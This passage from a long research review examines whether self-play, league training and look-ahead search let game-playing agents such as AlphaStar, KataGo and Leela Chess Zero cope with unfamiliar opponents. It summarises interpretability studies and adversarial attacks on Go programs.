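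TactiCrafter played 20 games against an identical copy of itself in each scenario, and the researchers repeated this three times. After every five games, they tested one copy against the benchmark's built-in scripted opponents. In Mushroom War, TactiCrafter's average result improved from 8 points behind to 1.8 points behind after 15 games. In Dash & Dine, it fell from 3 points ahead to 5.2 points behind after 20 games.

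Schipper and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the opponent's strategy matters in each game. In Mushroom War, a team that learns to divide the work and harvest faster benefits against almost anyone. In Dash & Dine, TactiCrafter adjusted its plans to a copy of itself, and those adjustments hurt it when the opponent changed. For instance, destroying potatoes is useful only if the other team needs them.

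They found related evidence by letting TactiCrafter play five games against one built-in opponent, then either the same opponent or a different one:

| | Average points difference | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom War, same opponent | +0.33 | 33% |
| Mushroom War, different opponent | −3.65 | 33% |
| Dash & Dine, same opponent | +2.73 | 60% |
| Dash & Dine, different opponent | −2.04 | 44% |

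The win rates fit the explanation, because changing opponents affected them only in Dash & Dine. The points fit it less well, because TactiCrafter's margin fell by about 4.0 points after a change of opponent in Mushroom War and 4.8 in Dash & Dine, which suggests that it specialized in both. Perhaps general improvements outweighed the specialization in Mushroom War but not in Dash & Dine. Even after a change, TactiCrafter did better than in its first game with no experience, so some of what it had learned was useful against other opponents.

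The measurements are also noisy. Each test during self-play consisted of one game against each of five built-in opponents, repeated across three runs. One of those opponents did nothing. In one series of Dash & Dine games, one copy led by 26 points in the fifth game and the other by 18 in the seventeenth. Some of those swings came from simple mistakes, such as checking the team's inventory for berries instead of looking for berry bushes. Chance could therefore explain part of the trend in either scenario.

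Schipper and colleagues suggest that TactiCrafter should discard its description of the old opponent when a new one arrives, while keeping what it has learned about the game. It should also avoid sabotage until it has identified the new opponent's goal.

### A Generals.io agent that trained only against itself

The best evidence against the need for a league comes from Generals.io, an online strategy game on a grid. Each player starts with one base, called a general, and wins by capturing the opponent's. Players gain soldiers by holding territory and castles. A castle takes many soldiers to capture but then keeps producing more. Fog hides most of the map, and both players move every half second.

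Results from an earlier agent suggested that self-play alone was inadequate. In *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, Straka and Schmid (2025) first trained a network to imitate strong players, then improved it through self-play. Self-play alone produced an "overly aggressive, exploitable strategy", in which the agent spent most of its time gathering an army and attacking, and experienced players could fend it off. Straka and Schmid added rewards for gaining land, soldiers and castles, then trained new versions against a pool of three recent ones. The final agent reached the top 25 on the public ranking, but won only about 10% of its games against the top five players.

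Their comparisons also show that progress within a training population can overstate general progress. The agent trained with the extra rewards beat the previous agent in 71.9% of games, and the agent trained with the pool as well beat that one in 70.2%. Against the original imitation network, however, the extra rewards raised the win rate only from 68.8% to 73.6%, and adding the pool did not raise it further.

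A year later, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) dropped these remedies in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. Their new agent started from random parameters, learned without human games or extra rewards, and played only against its current self during training. They trained it for seven days on four GPUs, then entered it on the public one-on-one ladder for two months.

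None of the opponents there had appeared in training. The agent won 946 of 1,147 rated games (82.5%) and ranked first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped the test. Against people rated at least 100, it won 69.6% of games. It also beat a leading handwritten program 13–0 and the 2025 agent 22–1, and a connection failure caused the one loss.

The agent never changed during the test, so a player who found a weakness could exploit it again in later games. The agent had a record of 189–67 against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, and 32–18 against another leading player, shimatetsu. These totals include 15 games that the two players played against it after the two-month test, of which the agent won 12. If either player had found a reliable way to beat it, their later results would probably have been better. Of the 24 opponents who played the agent at least ten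 times during the test, the one with the best record against it lost 12 of 21 games.

The paper does not report training a challenger against the finished agent or organizing a search for exploits. The players were trying to win ranked games that nobody had arranged in advance. A strong player who meets an agent hundreds of times has a good chance of noticing an obvious flaw, but may miss a strange strategy that a trained challenger would find. The results are therefore good evidence that the agent is strong in general, but weaker evidence that it is hard to exploit.

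#### Why self-play may have been enough

Straka and colleagues did not enter the latest version of their network. They used a running average of its parameters, which they updated after every training iteration:

θ̄_t = 0.999 θ̄_(t−1) + 0.001 θ_t

where θ_t is the network's latest parameters and θ̄_t is the average. This average covers roughly the last 1,000 iterations. The researchers suggest that it may preserve responses to opponents that the latest version has stopped meeting, which is one reason AlphaStar's league kept old players. From iteration 4,000 onwards, the average was stronger than the latest version by 65 Elo points on average, equivalent to winning about 59% of their games. That shows that averaging helped, though not that it did so by preserving old responses.

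The amount of training probably mattered too. The 2025 agent trained for 36 hours on one GPU, while the 2026 agent used 672 GPU-hours, nearly 19 times as much. Extra rewards still helped in shorter tests with the new system, but their average advantage fell from about 150 Elo points after 24 hours to 90 after 48. Longer training may have corrected faults that the earlier agent needed extra rewards to avoid. The two agents also had different network designs and starting points, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training time. Straka and colleagues also didn't train a version with a league, which might have been stronger still.

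Generals.io also differs from StarCraft in ways that make unfamiliar strategies less dangerous. All soldiers are alike, so a player cannot prepare a hidden unit that only one kind of defence can stop. A public scoreboard shows each player's total land and soldiers, so players automatically get some of the information they would have to scout for in StarCraft.

The agent appears to use such clues. The researchers divided the map into 64 patches and examined where one part of the network directed its attention in recorded games. After the two armies had met but before the agent had seen the enemy general, the attention peaked on the patch containing the general 32% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. They caution that this does not establish what role the signal plays in choosing moves. Still, the result is consistent with an agent that estimates where the enemy is and could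 adjust its play to match.

### When coevolution produced specialists

TactiCrafter and the 2026 Generals.io agent both trained only against themselves, but TactiCrafter lost ground against outsiders while the Generals.io agent beat almost everyone. The Generals.io agent had far more experience. Each iteration of its training collected about a million turns, and the version on the ladder came from iteration 38,000. At an average of 730 turns per game, that is around 50 million games, on maps that changed from game to game. TactiCrafter had 20 games in each scenario and carried forward a written description of one opponent, so it had little chance to discover that a plan worked only against a copy of itself.

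Training against fixed opponents produced specialists more consistently. The best 13-action build order from Ballinger's genetic algorithm lost to all three of the best coevolved orders. The programs ShinkaEvolve produced with DeepSeek won less than half as often against unseen opponents as against seen ones. Coevolution did better in both studies when it added new opponents while keeping old ones, although careful testing explains at least some of FAMOU's advantage.

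What an agent learns against one opponent often works against another, especially when it concerns efficient play or when the game has few specialized counters. These experiments therefore do not support the general claim that an agent has no decent response to strategies it did not evolve. The claim is more plausible when a new strategy demands a different kind of response, as when Ballinger attacked with his workers. StarCraft has many such strategies, so the success of self-play in Generals.io is only limited evidence that AlphaStar could have managed without its league or that it could handle an attack unlike any it had faced.

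## Whether a trained network can reason about an opponent's replies

Orthonormal's first claim, that AlphaStar never has the thought "if I did X, they could do Y", is about how the agent chooses its moves. Tests with held-out opponents measure only how well an agent plays against unfamiliar opponents. In 2019, the people debating this claim had little evidence except replays. Researchers have since examined the internals of several game-playing networks and found that some compute future moves before choosing the current one.

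### Predictions, hypotheticals and counterfactuals

Asking how an opponent would respond to an early expansion is different from predicting what the opponent will do next, because the answer depends on an action the player may never take. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, express this difference in the standard notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. P(Y = y | X = x) is the probability of y in the cases where X happens to be x, and P(Y = y | do(X = x)) is the probability of y when someone intervenes to set X to x.

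The two can be far apart. Suppose an opponent prepares an early attack in half of all games. A player who scouts well builds defences in 90% of the games in which an attack is coming and in 10% of the others. In this player's records, an attack follows in 90% of the games with defences and in only 10% of the games without. Both figures are good predictions. But a player who concluded that defences bring on attacks, and stopped building them, would still face an attack in half of all games:

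- P(attack | no defences) = 10%
- P(attack | do(no defences)) = 50%

The opponent in this example ignores the defences. A real opponent who saw them might call off the attack, and a player choosing a plan has to allow for that. If h is what the player has observed so far and V(x, y) is the chance of winning when plan x meets reply y, the best plan is

x\* = argmax_x Σ_y P(y | do(x), h) V(x, y)

Orthonormal writes "could" where this formula requires "would". A player only has to know an opponent's options to work out what the opponent could do, and a cautious player can then pick the plan whose worst reply does the least damage. Chess programs do roughly this. In StarCraft, preparing for the worst reply to everything would take too many resources, so a player also needs some idea of which replies are likely.

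Pearl reserves the word "counterfactual" for questions about what would have happened. After losing to Dark Templar, a player might ask whether building detectors would have prevented the loss. Answering this means changing only the player's own choice and keeping the rest of the game as it was, including the opponent's hidden decision to build a Dark Shrine. Such questions help a player learn from a loss, but the player doesn't need them to choose the next move. In discussions of game-playing agents, "counterfactual reasoning" usually has the looser meaning of working out how an opponent would respond to different actions and choosing accordingly. Orthonormal's argument is about reasoning in this looser sense.

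### Telling a reasoner from a store of answers

Two StarCraft agents could act identically in every situation that came up in training, even if one had memorized a counter for each situation and the other worked out the opponent's possible replies each time. They would get the same results in the league and against any other opponent who kept to familiar situations. Training that rewards only wins therefore wouldn't favor either agent, and which one it produced would depend on which was easier for the network to learn.

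Some observations could still distinguish an agent that reasons about its opponent's replies from one that relies on stored counters. In an unfamiliar situation, the agent with stored counters can only use the one that seems closest. Extra computing time before a move might help the reasoner but would not help the other agent. The reasoner should also have internal activity that represents the opponent's reply, and altering that activity should change its move.

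A more direct test is to change one fact about what the opponent can do. Suppose both agents add defences at the same point in every game, because an early ground attack could arrive soon afterwards. A researcher then puts both agents on a map where rocks block the only ground route between the bases. The agents can see the rocks, and early units cannot clear them. The agent that reasons about replies should infer that the attack can no longer arrive and spend the money on workers instead. The agent with stored counters should build its defences as usual. As a control, the researcher puts the same rocks where they block nothing. If an agent skips its defences there too, it is reacting to the sight of rocks rather than to the blocked route.

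Neither passing nor failing this test would be conclusive. A network could pass without considering any reply if it had learned a general rule, such as building fewer defences when the enemy has a long way to walk. A network that does reason about replies could fail if it had never encountered rocks and didn't know that they block armies. Testing a series of changes that each call for a different response would make it less likely that a network passed through a lucky rule. Real networks may also combine general rules with some reasoning about replies.

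### The exchange between orthonormal and Christiano

Orthonormal accepted in the post that training could reproduce a reasoner's policy, but not the reasoning. Paul Christiano asked in the comments what the difference was supposed to be, since he saw causal reasoning as another computation that training could find. He thought the network's size mattered more than any missing ingredient. He put AlphaStar's policy at about 80 million parameters and guessed that competing with a human would take between a trillion and a quadrillion.

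Christiano's main example was AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. The full program searches a tree of possible continuations before each move, but its network can also play alone, choosing a move from the current position without searching. According to Christiano, the network alone is about as strong as the professional Fan Hui and copes well with positions it never saw in training. He asked how this differed from "if I see X, I do Y".

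Orthonormal and another reader replied that search had shaped AlphaGo Zero's network. During training, the network learned from the games it played and, indirectly, from the many continuations it explored, whereas AlphaStar trained without search. A third commenter added that training with search also produces sensible answers to crude tricks, which serious players never try because they are so easy to refute.

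Christiano answered that AlphaGo Zero trained only on positions that arose in its own games. He thought search made training faster and more stable, perhaps by a factor of ten, but that the difference was not fundamental. He added that a network could also learn the results of look-ahead by imitating people who had looked ahead, although he accepted that this would work only in the kinds of situations that occur in human games.

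AlphaGo Zero's training partly supports each side. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) describes training the network to match its own search on every position visited during a game. The network therefore trained only on positions that arose in play, but its target at each one summarized replies that the search had tried but that were never played. AlphaStar's agents learned from wins and losses, so AlphaGo Zero's network doesn't show that AlphaStar's method would lead to the same ability.

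The remaining disagreement was about how much computing would be needed, and neither side offered a measurement. The amount would be prohibitive, orthonormal thought. Christiano was willing to bet that the AlphaStar method could match AlphaZero's network, with no search at any stage, using less than ten times AlphaZero's computing.

### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that, like AlphaGo Zero, combines a network with search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network takes one board position and gives a probability for each legal move. On its own, it has a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess.

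They needed positions that were hard to solve at a glance. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move, and kept the roughly 22,500 that the network solved and a smaller, weaker version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn has to capture it, then gives checkmate with a rook on the third move, counting each player's turn as one move. Giving up the knight makes sense only because the rook can then give checkmate.

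The network keeps a separate set of internal values, or activations, for each square of the board. To measure a square's importance, the researchers replaced its activations with those from a slightly altered board, such as one with a piece added or removed. They chose alterations that upset the full network's choice but hardly affected the weaker network, so a simple visual pattern is unlikely to explain the results. In the tenth layer, replacing the activations on the square where the third move lands had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any other square, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, was equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

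One link in the network carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. In over a tenth of the puzzles, cutting this link, one of about 1.5 million of its kind, reduced the correct move's probability by at least the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 18%. A simple classifier could also predict the third move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% from the activations of a network with random parameters.

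The evidence is weakest for the second move, the opponent's reply. Its squares mattered much less, and Jenner and colleagues aren't sure why. The reply may be obvious in most of these puzzles, since in 83% of them it lands on the same square as the first move, often to capture a sacrificed piece. The third move usually works only after a particular reply, so the network must allow for that reply somehow. But the study followed a single line of play in each puzzle, so it did not test whether the network compares several replies, as a player must to reject X because of Y and choose X′ instead. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves and processes information up to seven moves ahead, although this varies greatly with the position.

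#### When the network finds the move and plays another

A network can also find the winning move by looking ahead and then output a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela's network would choose if it stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which the move read from a middle layer was the winning one but the final output was a different move. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found still occurred in these puzzles, and a classifier could read the third move from the network with up to 79% accuracy.

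The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87% of these puzzles, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. They tested this by shifting the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. They also ran the search that had supplied Leela's training targets, and it put an average of 93% of its weight on the winning move. The network would therefore have learned the right answer if it had trained on these positions, but it most likely never did.

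Such networks often cope well with unseen positions, as Christiano remarked, but a habit that works in ordinary games can override a correct calculation in a rare one. A bad move is therefore poor evidence that a network cannot look ahead.

The objection about search also applies to Leela. According to Jenner and colleagues, this version of the network learned from the results of an earlier model's searches. Leela is good evidence that a network can look ahead, but not that it would learn to do so from wins and losses alone.

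### Planning in networks that never trained with search

Better evidence on that point comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push may make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a DRC agent, which repeats its internal computation three times before each step. It learned by reinforcement over 250 million steps. Like AlphaStar, it was model-free, meaning it had no simulator for looking ahead and no search results to copy.

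Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained simple classifiers on the agent's activations to predict whether it would later step onto each square or push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels the agent began with an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, and replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, its plans improved.

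To test whether the agent acted on these plans, researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the activations to mark the short route as unused and the long one as planned. The agent walked the long route in 90–99% of levels, depending on the layer they altered, compared with 28–34% after random alterations of a similar size. When they tried to make it push a box along the long route, they succeeded in 56–81% of levels, compared with 4–32% for random alterations.

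In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in another DRC network. Certain groups of activations represent pushing a box in a given direction from a given square. The connections between them encode how each push changes the box's position, which amounts to part of a model of the game's rules. When a route runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so that another route can replace it. Stopping 59 of these groups from carrying information between steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when the same was done to the other 37 groups.

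These results are strong evidence against the idea that networks trained by reinforcement learning can only store answers. DRC's repeated computation probably suits planning, but Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a version without the repetitions and in a more ordinary network. They leave open whether a generic agent could learn to plan in a generic environment.

Sokoban has no opponent, however. Bush and colleagues give examples of the agent planning in levels where walls appear and disappear, which resembles the test with the rocks, but no opponent is placing the walls to spoil the agent's plan. In a two-player game, the network would have to represent another player's choices. This may be easier than it seems when one network plays both sides, as Leela's does. Its input always shows the board from the point of view of the player to move, so what it has learned about good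 moves applies to the opponent too. Reusing that learning is harder for AlphaStar, which used a separate network for each race and could not see the whole map.

#### Language models that write out the replies

Language models trained to reason in text sometimes spell out an opponent's replies. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructs trees of moves and replies from what such models write while playing four-in-a-row, and concludes that their planning is short-sighted. The written reasoning may also differ from the computation that picks the move. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a model trained with reinforcement learning that played a two-player game on a nine-square board. The model wrote a plan like "if Player 2 plays here, Player 1 will have to play there" and chose an optimal move, but miscounted the pieces on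 the board in the same passage. The paper takes this as a sign that the model was responding to features of the prompt instead of searching. Written look-ahead is therefore weaker evidence of reasoning about replies than the experiments that altered activations.

### What the world-model theorems prove

We can also approach the first claim by asking what any sufficiently capable agent must have learned, whatever its design. Richens and Everitt prove a result of this kind for changes that act on one part of the environment by a fixed rule, such as forcing a variable to take a certain value, and for random mixtures of these changes. If an agent's regret, the amount by which its average score falls short of the best possible, stays low under all of them, then its choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment. For small regret, the model's error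 grows in proportion to the regret.

The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose that building defences scores +1 if an attack comes and −1 if it doesn't, while not building them scores 0. Attacks occur naturally with unknown probability q. The experimenter forces an attack with probability p and otherwise leaves things alone, so the total chance of an attack is p + (1 − p)q. A perfect agent starts building defences when this chance reaches one half. If it switches at p = 0.375, then 0.375 + 0.625q = 0.5, so the experimenter can infer that the natural probability of an attack is q = 0.2.

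The theorem holds for almost all environments of the kind it covers, and the agent may know which change has taken place. It also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the part of the environment that determines its score. In the example, building defences has no effect on whether the attack comes. An opponent who sees the defences and calls off the attack breaks this assumption, so the theorem as proved does not cover an opponent's replies. Richens and Everitt expect they could remove this restriction.

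Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do allow actions to change the environment. Their agent receives goals, such as reaching one state and then another, and has to do nearly as well as the best possible agent on goals with up to n steps. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, an observer can recover an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

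|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where δ is the agent's greatest failure rate relative to the best possible. For an outcome that occurs half the time and an agent that never falls short (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.1 when n = 51 and 0.05 when n = 201. An agent that handles longer goals must therefore have learned a more accurate model. An agent that pursues only immediate results need not have learned one at all.

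The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that its probabilities never change, and that the agent sees all of it. An opponent with a fixed way of playing can count as part of such an environment, but one who learns from game to game changes the probabilities. The probabilities would stay constant if the state included what the opponent has learned, but the agent cannot observe that. Fog of war also hides part of the state, even against a fixed opponent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that the agent sees only in part. Such an extension would cover fog of war, but would not by itself cover an opponent who keeps changing.

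The theorem also requires an agent to be competent at many goals, because each choice between goals reveals a little more of its model. AlphaStar has only one real goal, winning, although it could take a human build order as an instruction. Richens and colleagues note that they prove only that the agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent plans with it.

The theorems lend some support to orthonormal's inference from poor reasoning to poor answers. Under their assumptions, an agent whose choices reveal no accurate model must do badly on some goals or after some changes. The reverse does not follow, because an agent that does badly may have a good model but plan poorly with it.

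### How far the first claim holds

The first claim is unproven for AlphaStar. None of these studies examined its network, and orthonormal inferred from its play that it did not consider the opponent's replies. Its loss to Serral, in which it kept rebuilding beaten units, fits the claim well. But an agent that does consider replies might play this way if a habit overrode its calculations, as in Leela's forgotten puzzles, or if it misjudged which units would win. The Terran units trapped behind their own factories are even weaker evidence, because that mistake involved no opponent. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that in the games people have examined closely, the opponent's possible replies had little visible influence on AlphaStar's overall strategy.

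Someone with access to the network could train a classifier to predict the opponent's next building from AlphaStar's activations, then alter the activations to represent a different building and see whether AlphaStar changes what it builds. That would test whether it acts on predictions. To test for counterfactual reasoning, they would also have to check whether the predicted reply changes with the plan AlphaStar is considering.

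The claim is too strong as a statement about the whole method. The Sokoban agents learned from reinforcement alone to form, revise and follow plans. But none of this work shows a network trained without search weighing an opponent's alternative replies in a game with hidden information, and Christiano's estimate of how much training that would take remains a guess. The amount of training may not be the main obstacle. Each of AlphaStar's main agents processed about 200 billion steps, some 800 times as many as Bush's Sokoban agent, although a step of StarCraft is far more complicated. What the training rewards could matter more. Every Sokoban level has a new layout, so stored solutions help little. In a league whose members keep to a few solid builds, stored counters win games, so an agent gains little by learning to work out an opponent's replies.

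## Whether explicit look-ahead search removes the weakness

A programmer can build look-ahead into a program instead of relying on a network to learn it. The program then simulates its own options and the opponent's replies before every move. If AlphaStar struggled against unfamiliar strategies because it never considered replies, a program that searches this way should struggle much less. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly in Go, where one of the strongest programs in the world searched thousands of positions per move and still lost almost every game to a strategy that amateurs can beat.

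### How a network guides the search

Go has far too many possible continuations to examine them all. Strong programs use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of future positions one position at a time, and they use a neural network to decide where the tree should grow. The network gives each legal move a probability of being the right one and estimates the chance of winning from each position. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, set out the rule that the search follows. At the program's own turns, it moves down the tree to the move c with the highest value of

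V(c) + α P(c) √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

where V(c) is the average estimate for the positions examined so far after c, and P(c) is the probability the network gave to c. N is the size of the tree below the current position, counting that position, n(c) is the size of the part that follows c, and α controls how widely the search explores. At the opponent's turns, the search prefers moves that look bad for the program. Each time it reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree, it adds the position and asks the network to evaluate it. This counts as one visit. After a set number of visits, the program usually plays the move it has examined most.

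The network therefore affects the search through both P and V. P determines which moves the search examines early. For an unexamined move, n(c) is 0, so the second term is αP(c)√(N − 1). With α = 1, this term reaches 1 after about 100 visits if the network gave the move a probability of 10%, but only after about a million if it gave 0.1%. The network also supplies the estimates that make up V, except where the search reaches the end of the game and can use the real result. If the network misjudges a whole class of positions, the search may misjudge every move that leads to them.

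### Beating KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling all the empty points next to it. KataGo had learned by playing itself and was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it.

The researchers trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary also searched, but it predicted KataGo's replies with KataGo's own network, so it could plan around the moves KataGo was likely to make.

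Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of its games against the network alone, but could no longer exploit KataGo at 32 or more visits per move. Two passes in a row end the game, so even a short search can reach the final score and show that passing loses.

Wang and colleagues then blocked premature passing and trained a second adversary, which found a different trick. It places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. More search helped much less against this attack:

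| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| no search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits can take over an hour per move on a good home computer. With only 50 games at each of the two highest settings, the difference between 82% and 72% could be due to chance, but the drop from 97% is too large for that.

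The adversary is a weak Go player that ranked as a novice on a public server over more than 2,300 games. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned its attack by studying its games and then used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on that server, a version of KataGo, and beat it even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move.

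KataGo thus lacked a decent response to a strategy outside its training, the weakness described in orthonormal's fourth claim, even though it explicitly simulates replies. A lack of look-ahead therefore can't be the only cause. But KataGo trained by self-play and not in a league, and Wang and colleagues suggest that population methods like AlphaStar's might be more robust. Their experiments don't show how well a program with both league training and search would do.

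### Why more search helped only in part

To see what more search would change, Pelrine chose ten positions from games that KataGo had lost, each the last point at which KataGo could still have won. KataGo had used 1,600 visits in those games and chosen a losing move in all ten positions. With 50,000 visits it found a winning move in five of them, and with 500,000 it found one in eight.

However, an adversary that trains against deeper search can set deeper traps. KataGo's decisive mistake came an average of 6.4 moves before the ring could be captured when it played with 1,600 visits, and 8.4 moves before when it played with 10 million. The researchers also gave KataGo 1 billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost with 1 million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

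Even a billion visits may not be enough. If there are 200 legal moves at each turn, there are 1.6 billion sequences of four moves and about 2.6 × 10^18 of eight. The search can look eight moves ahead only by following the few lines that the network rates highly, and it then relies on the network again to evaluate the positions where those lines stop. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that such networks have difficulty evaluating groups that loop around and connect to themselves, which seldom arise in ordinary games. People don't need a deep search to handle these groups. In a game that the researchers analysed closely, they thought even someone who had played for a few months might have found the move that saved the ring.

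The falling win rates may exaggerate how much search helps. The adversary planned its moves as if KataGo did not search, an assumption that becomes less accurate the more KataGo searches. An earlier adversary did better when it also simulated KataGo's search. This problem does not affect the tests on individual positions, which show that search reduces the weakness but does not remove it.

### Training KataGo to resist the attack

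Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of removing the weakness. After each one, they trained new adversaries against the defended program:

| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| practice from attack positions, to December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| practice from attack positions, to December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
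| practice from attack positions, to May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| nine rounds against new adversaries | ring, last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| nine rounds against new adversaries | ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| nine rounds against new adversaries | the same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| different network design | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo's developer introduced the first defence by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions typical of the attack. The original adversary then stopped winning, but new ones won with variations of the attack. One used an unrelated trick in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. This "gift" attack weakened faster than the ring attacks as KataGo searched more.

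For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. With at least 16 visits, each new version of KataGo usually beat the adversaries it had already faced. But slightly different rings could still defeat it, although people find these variations about equally easy to handle. Training against some rings evidently didn't give KataGo a general understanding of them.

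Search seems to have helped more after this training. The separately trained adversary's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when KataGo's search increased from 512 to 4,096 visits. The original attack had won 97% of its games against the undefended program at 4,096 visits. But the last adversary of the series, which trained longer, still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits. Its training used about a quarter as much compute as the defended program's.

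The third defence tested whether the design of KataGo's network caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which analyses a board by combining information from neighbouring points, and its developer had suggested that this might not work for large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant points directly. That program was also vulnerable, so they now suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only copies of itself may rarely explore unusual positions.

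### When the opponent chooses what happens next

Go players see the whole board, but in a game with hidden information, a search also has to consider what each player knows. An estimate of a position's value that is correct for one opponent strategy can be badly wrong for another. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) illustrates this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win counts double if either player chose scissors. In equilibrium, both players choose rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%.

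Suppose a search in rock-paper-scissors stops after the first player's secret choice, before the second player has chosen. If it evaluates each choice against a second player who uses the equilibrium mixture, all three have a value of 0. Because the values are tied, the search might choose rock every time instead of mixing. An opponent who noticed could play paper and win every game.

Brown and colleagues solve this by letting the simulated opponent choose among several strategies, or continuations, for the rest of the game. The opponent must make the same choice in all situations that it cannot tell apart. In this game there are three possible continuations:

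| First player's choice | Opponent continues with rock | with paper | with scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| rock | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| paper | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| scissors | −2 | +2 | 0 |

The searcher now chooses the mixture with the best worst-case payoff across the opponent's continuations, which is the equilibrium. But if the designers forget to include scissors among those continuations, the best mixture appears to be 80% paper and 20% scissors. This mixture gains 0.4 points per game against both rock and paper, and loses 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points per game against scissors.

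Brown and colleagues prove that the method finds part of an equilibrium strategy if the continuations include every fixed plan the opponent could follow and the program knows their exact values against its own equilibrium play. A search that begins partway through a game must also prevent the opponent from gaining by changing earlier moves. *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) also states that the approach leads to an equilibrium once a program has generated enough continuations. The guarantee does not hold if the program has only a few continuations or inaccurate values for them.

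A small number of continuations can work well in poker. Brown and colleagues' program, Modicum, starts from a rough equilibrium for the whole game. For the second round of betting, it uses four continuations: the opponent's strategy in that equilibrium and three versions of it that respectively fold, call and raise more often. For the first round, it generates ten by repeatedly finding a good response to its own current strategy, much as double oracle does. The opponent can choose a different continuation in each situation it can distinguish, so ten continuations across 100 such situations allow 10^100 combined strategies.

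They also tested how well the search handles an unfamiliar action. In a shortened form of poker, an opponent bet three-quarters of the pot, although the program had prepared only for bets of half the pot or the whole pot. With a single continuation, the search was more exploitable than a program that treated the bet as one of the familiar sizes. With 16 continuations, it was almost as hard to exploit as if it had prepared for the bet from the start. This result supports look-ahead more than the Go results do, but the unfamiliar bet lay between two familiar ones, and the program could use their values to estimate what would follow.

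Several continuations also helped in full games against Baby Tartanian8, which had won the 2016 computer poker competition. Modicum lost by 57 thousandths of a big blind per hand without search and by 10 with a single continuation, but won by 6 with several. That win had a 95% margin of error of 5, so the advantage was small.

### Why StarCraft II is harder to search

StarCraft II is a much larger game to search. AlphaStar takes thousands of actions in a game, according to Vinyals and colleagues, and has about 10^26 options for each. One action and one reply by an opponent with as many options could therefore combine in about 10^52 ways, compared with 40,000 in a Go position with 200 legal moves. A surprise attack can also take minutes to prepare. AlphaStar is limited to 22 actions in five seconds, so it could take over 500 in two minutes, whereas the ring attacks on KataGo needed a look-ahead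 of only about eight moves.

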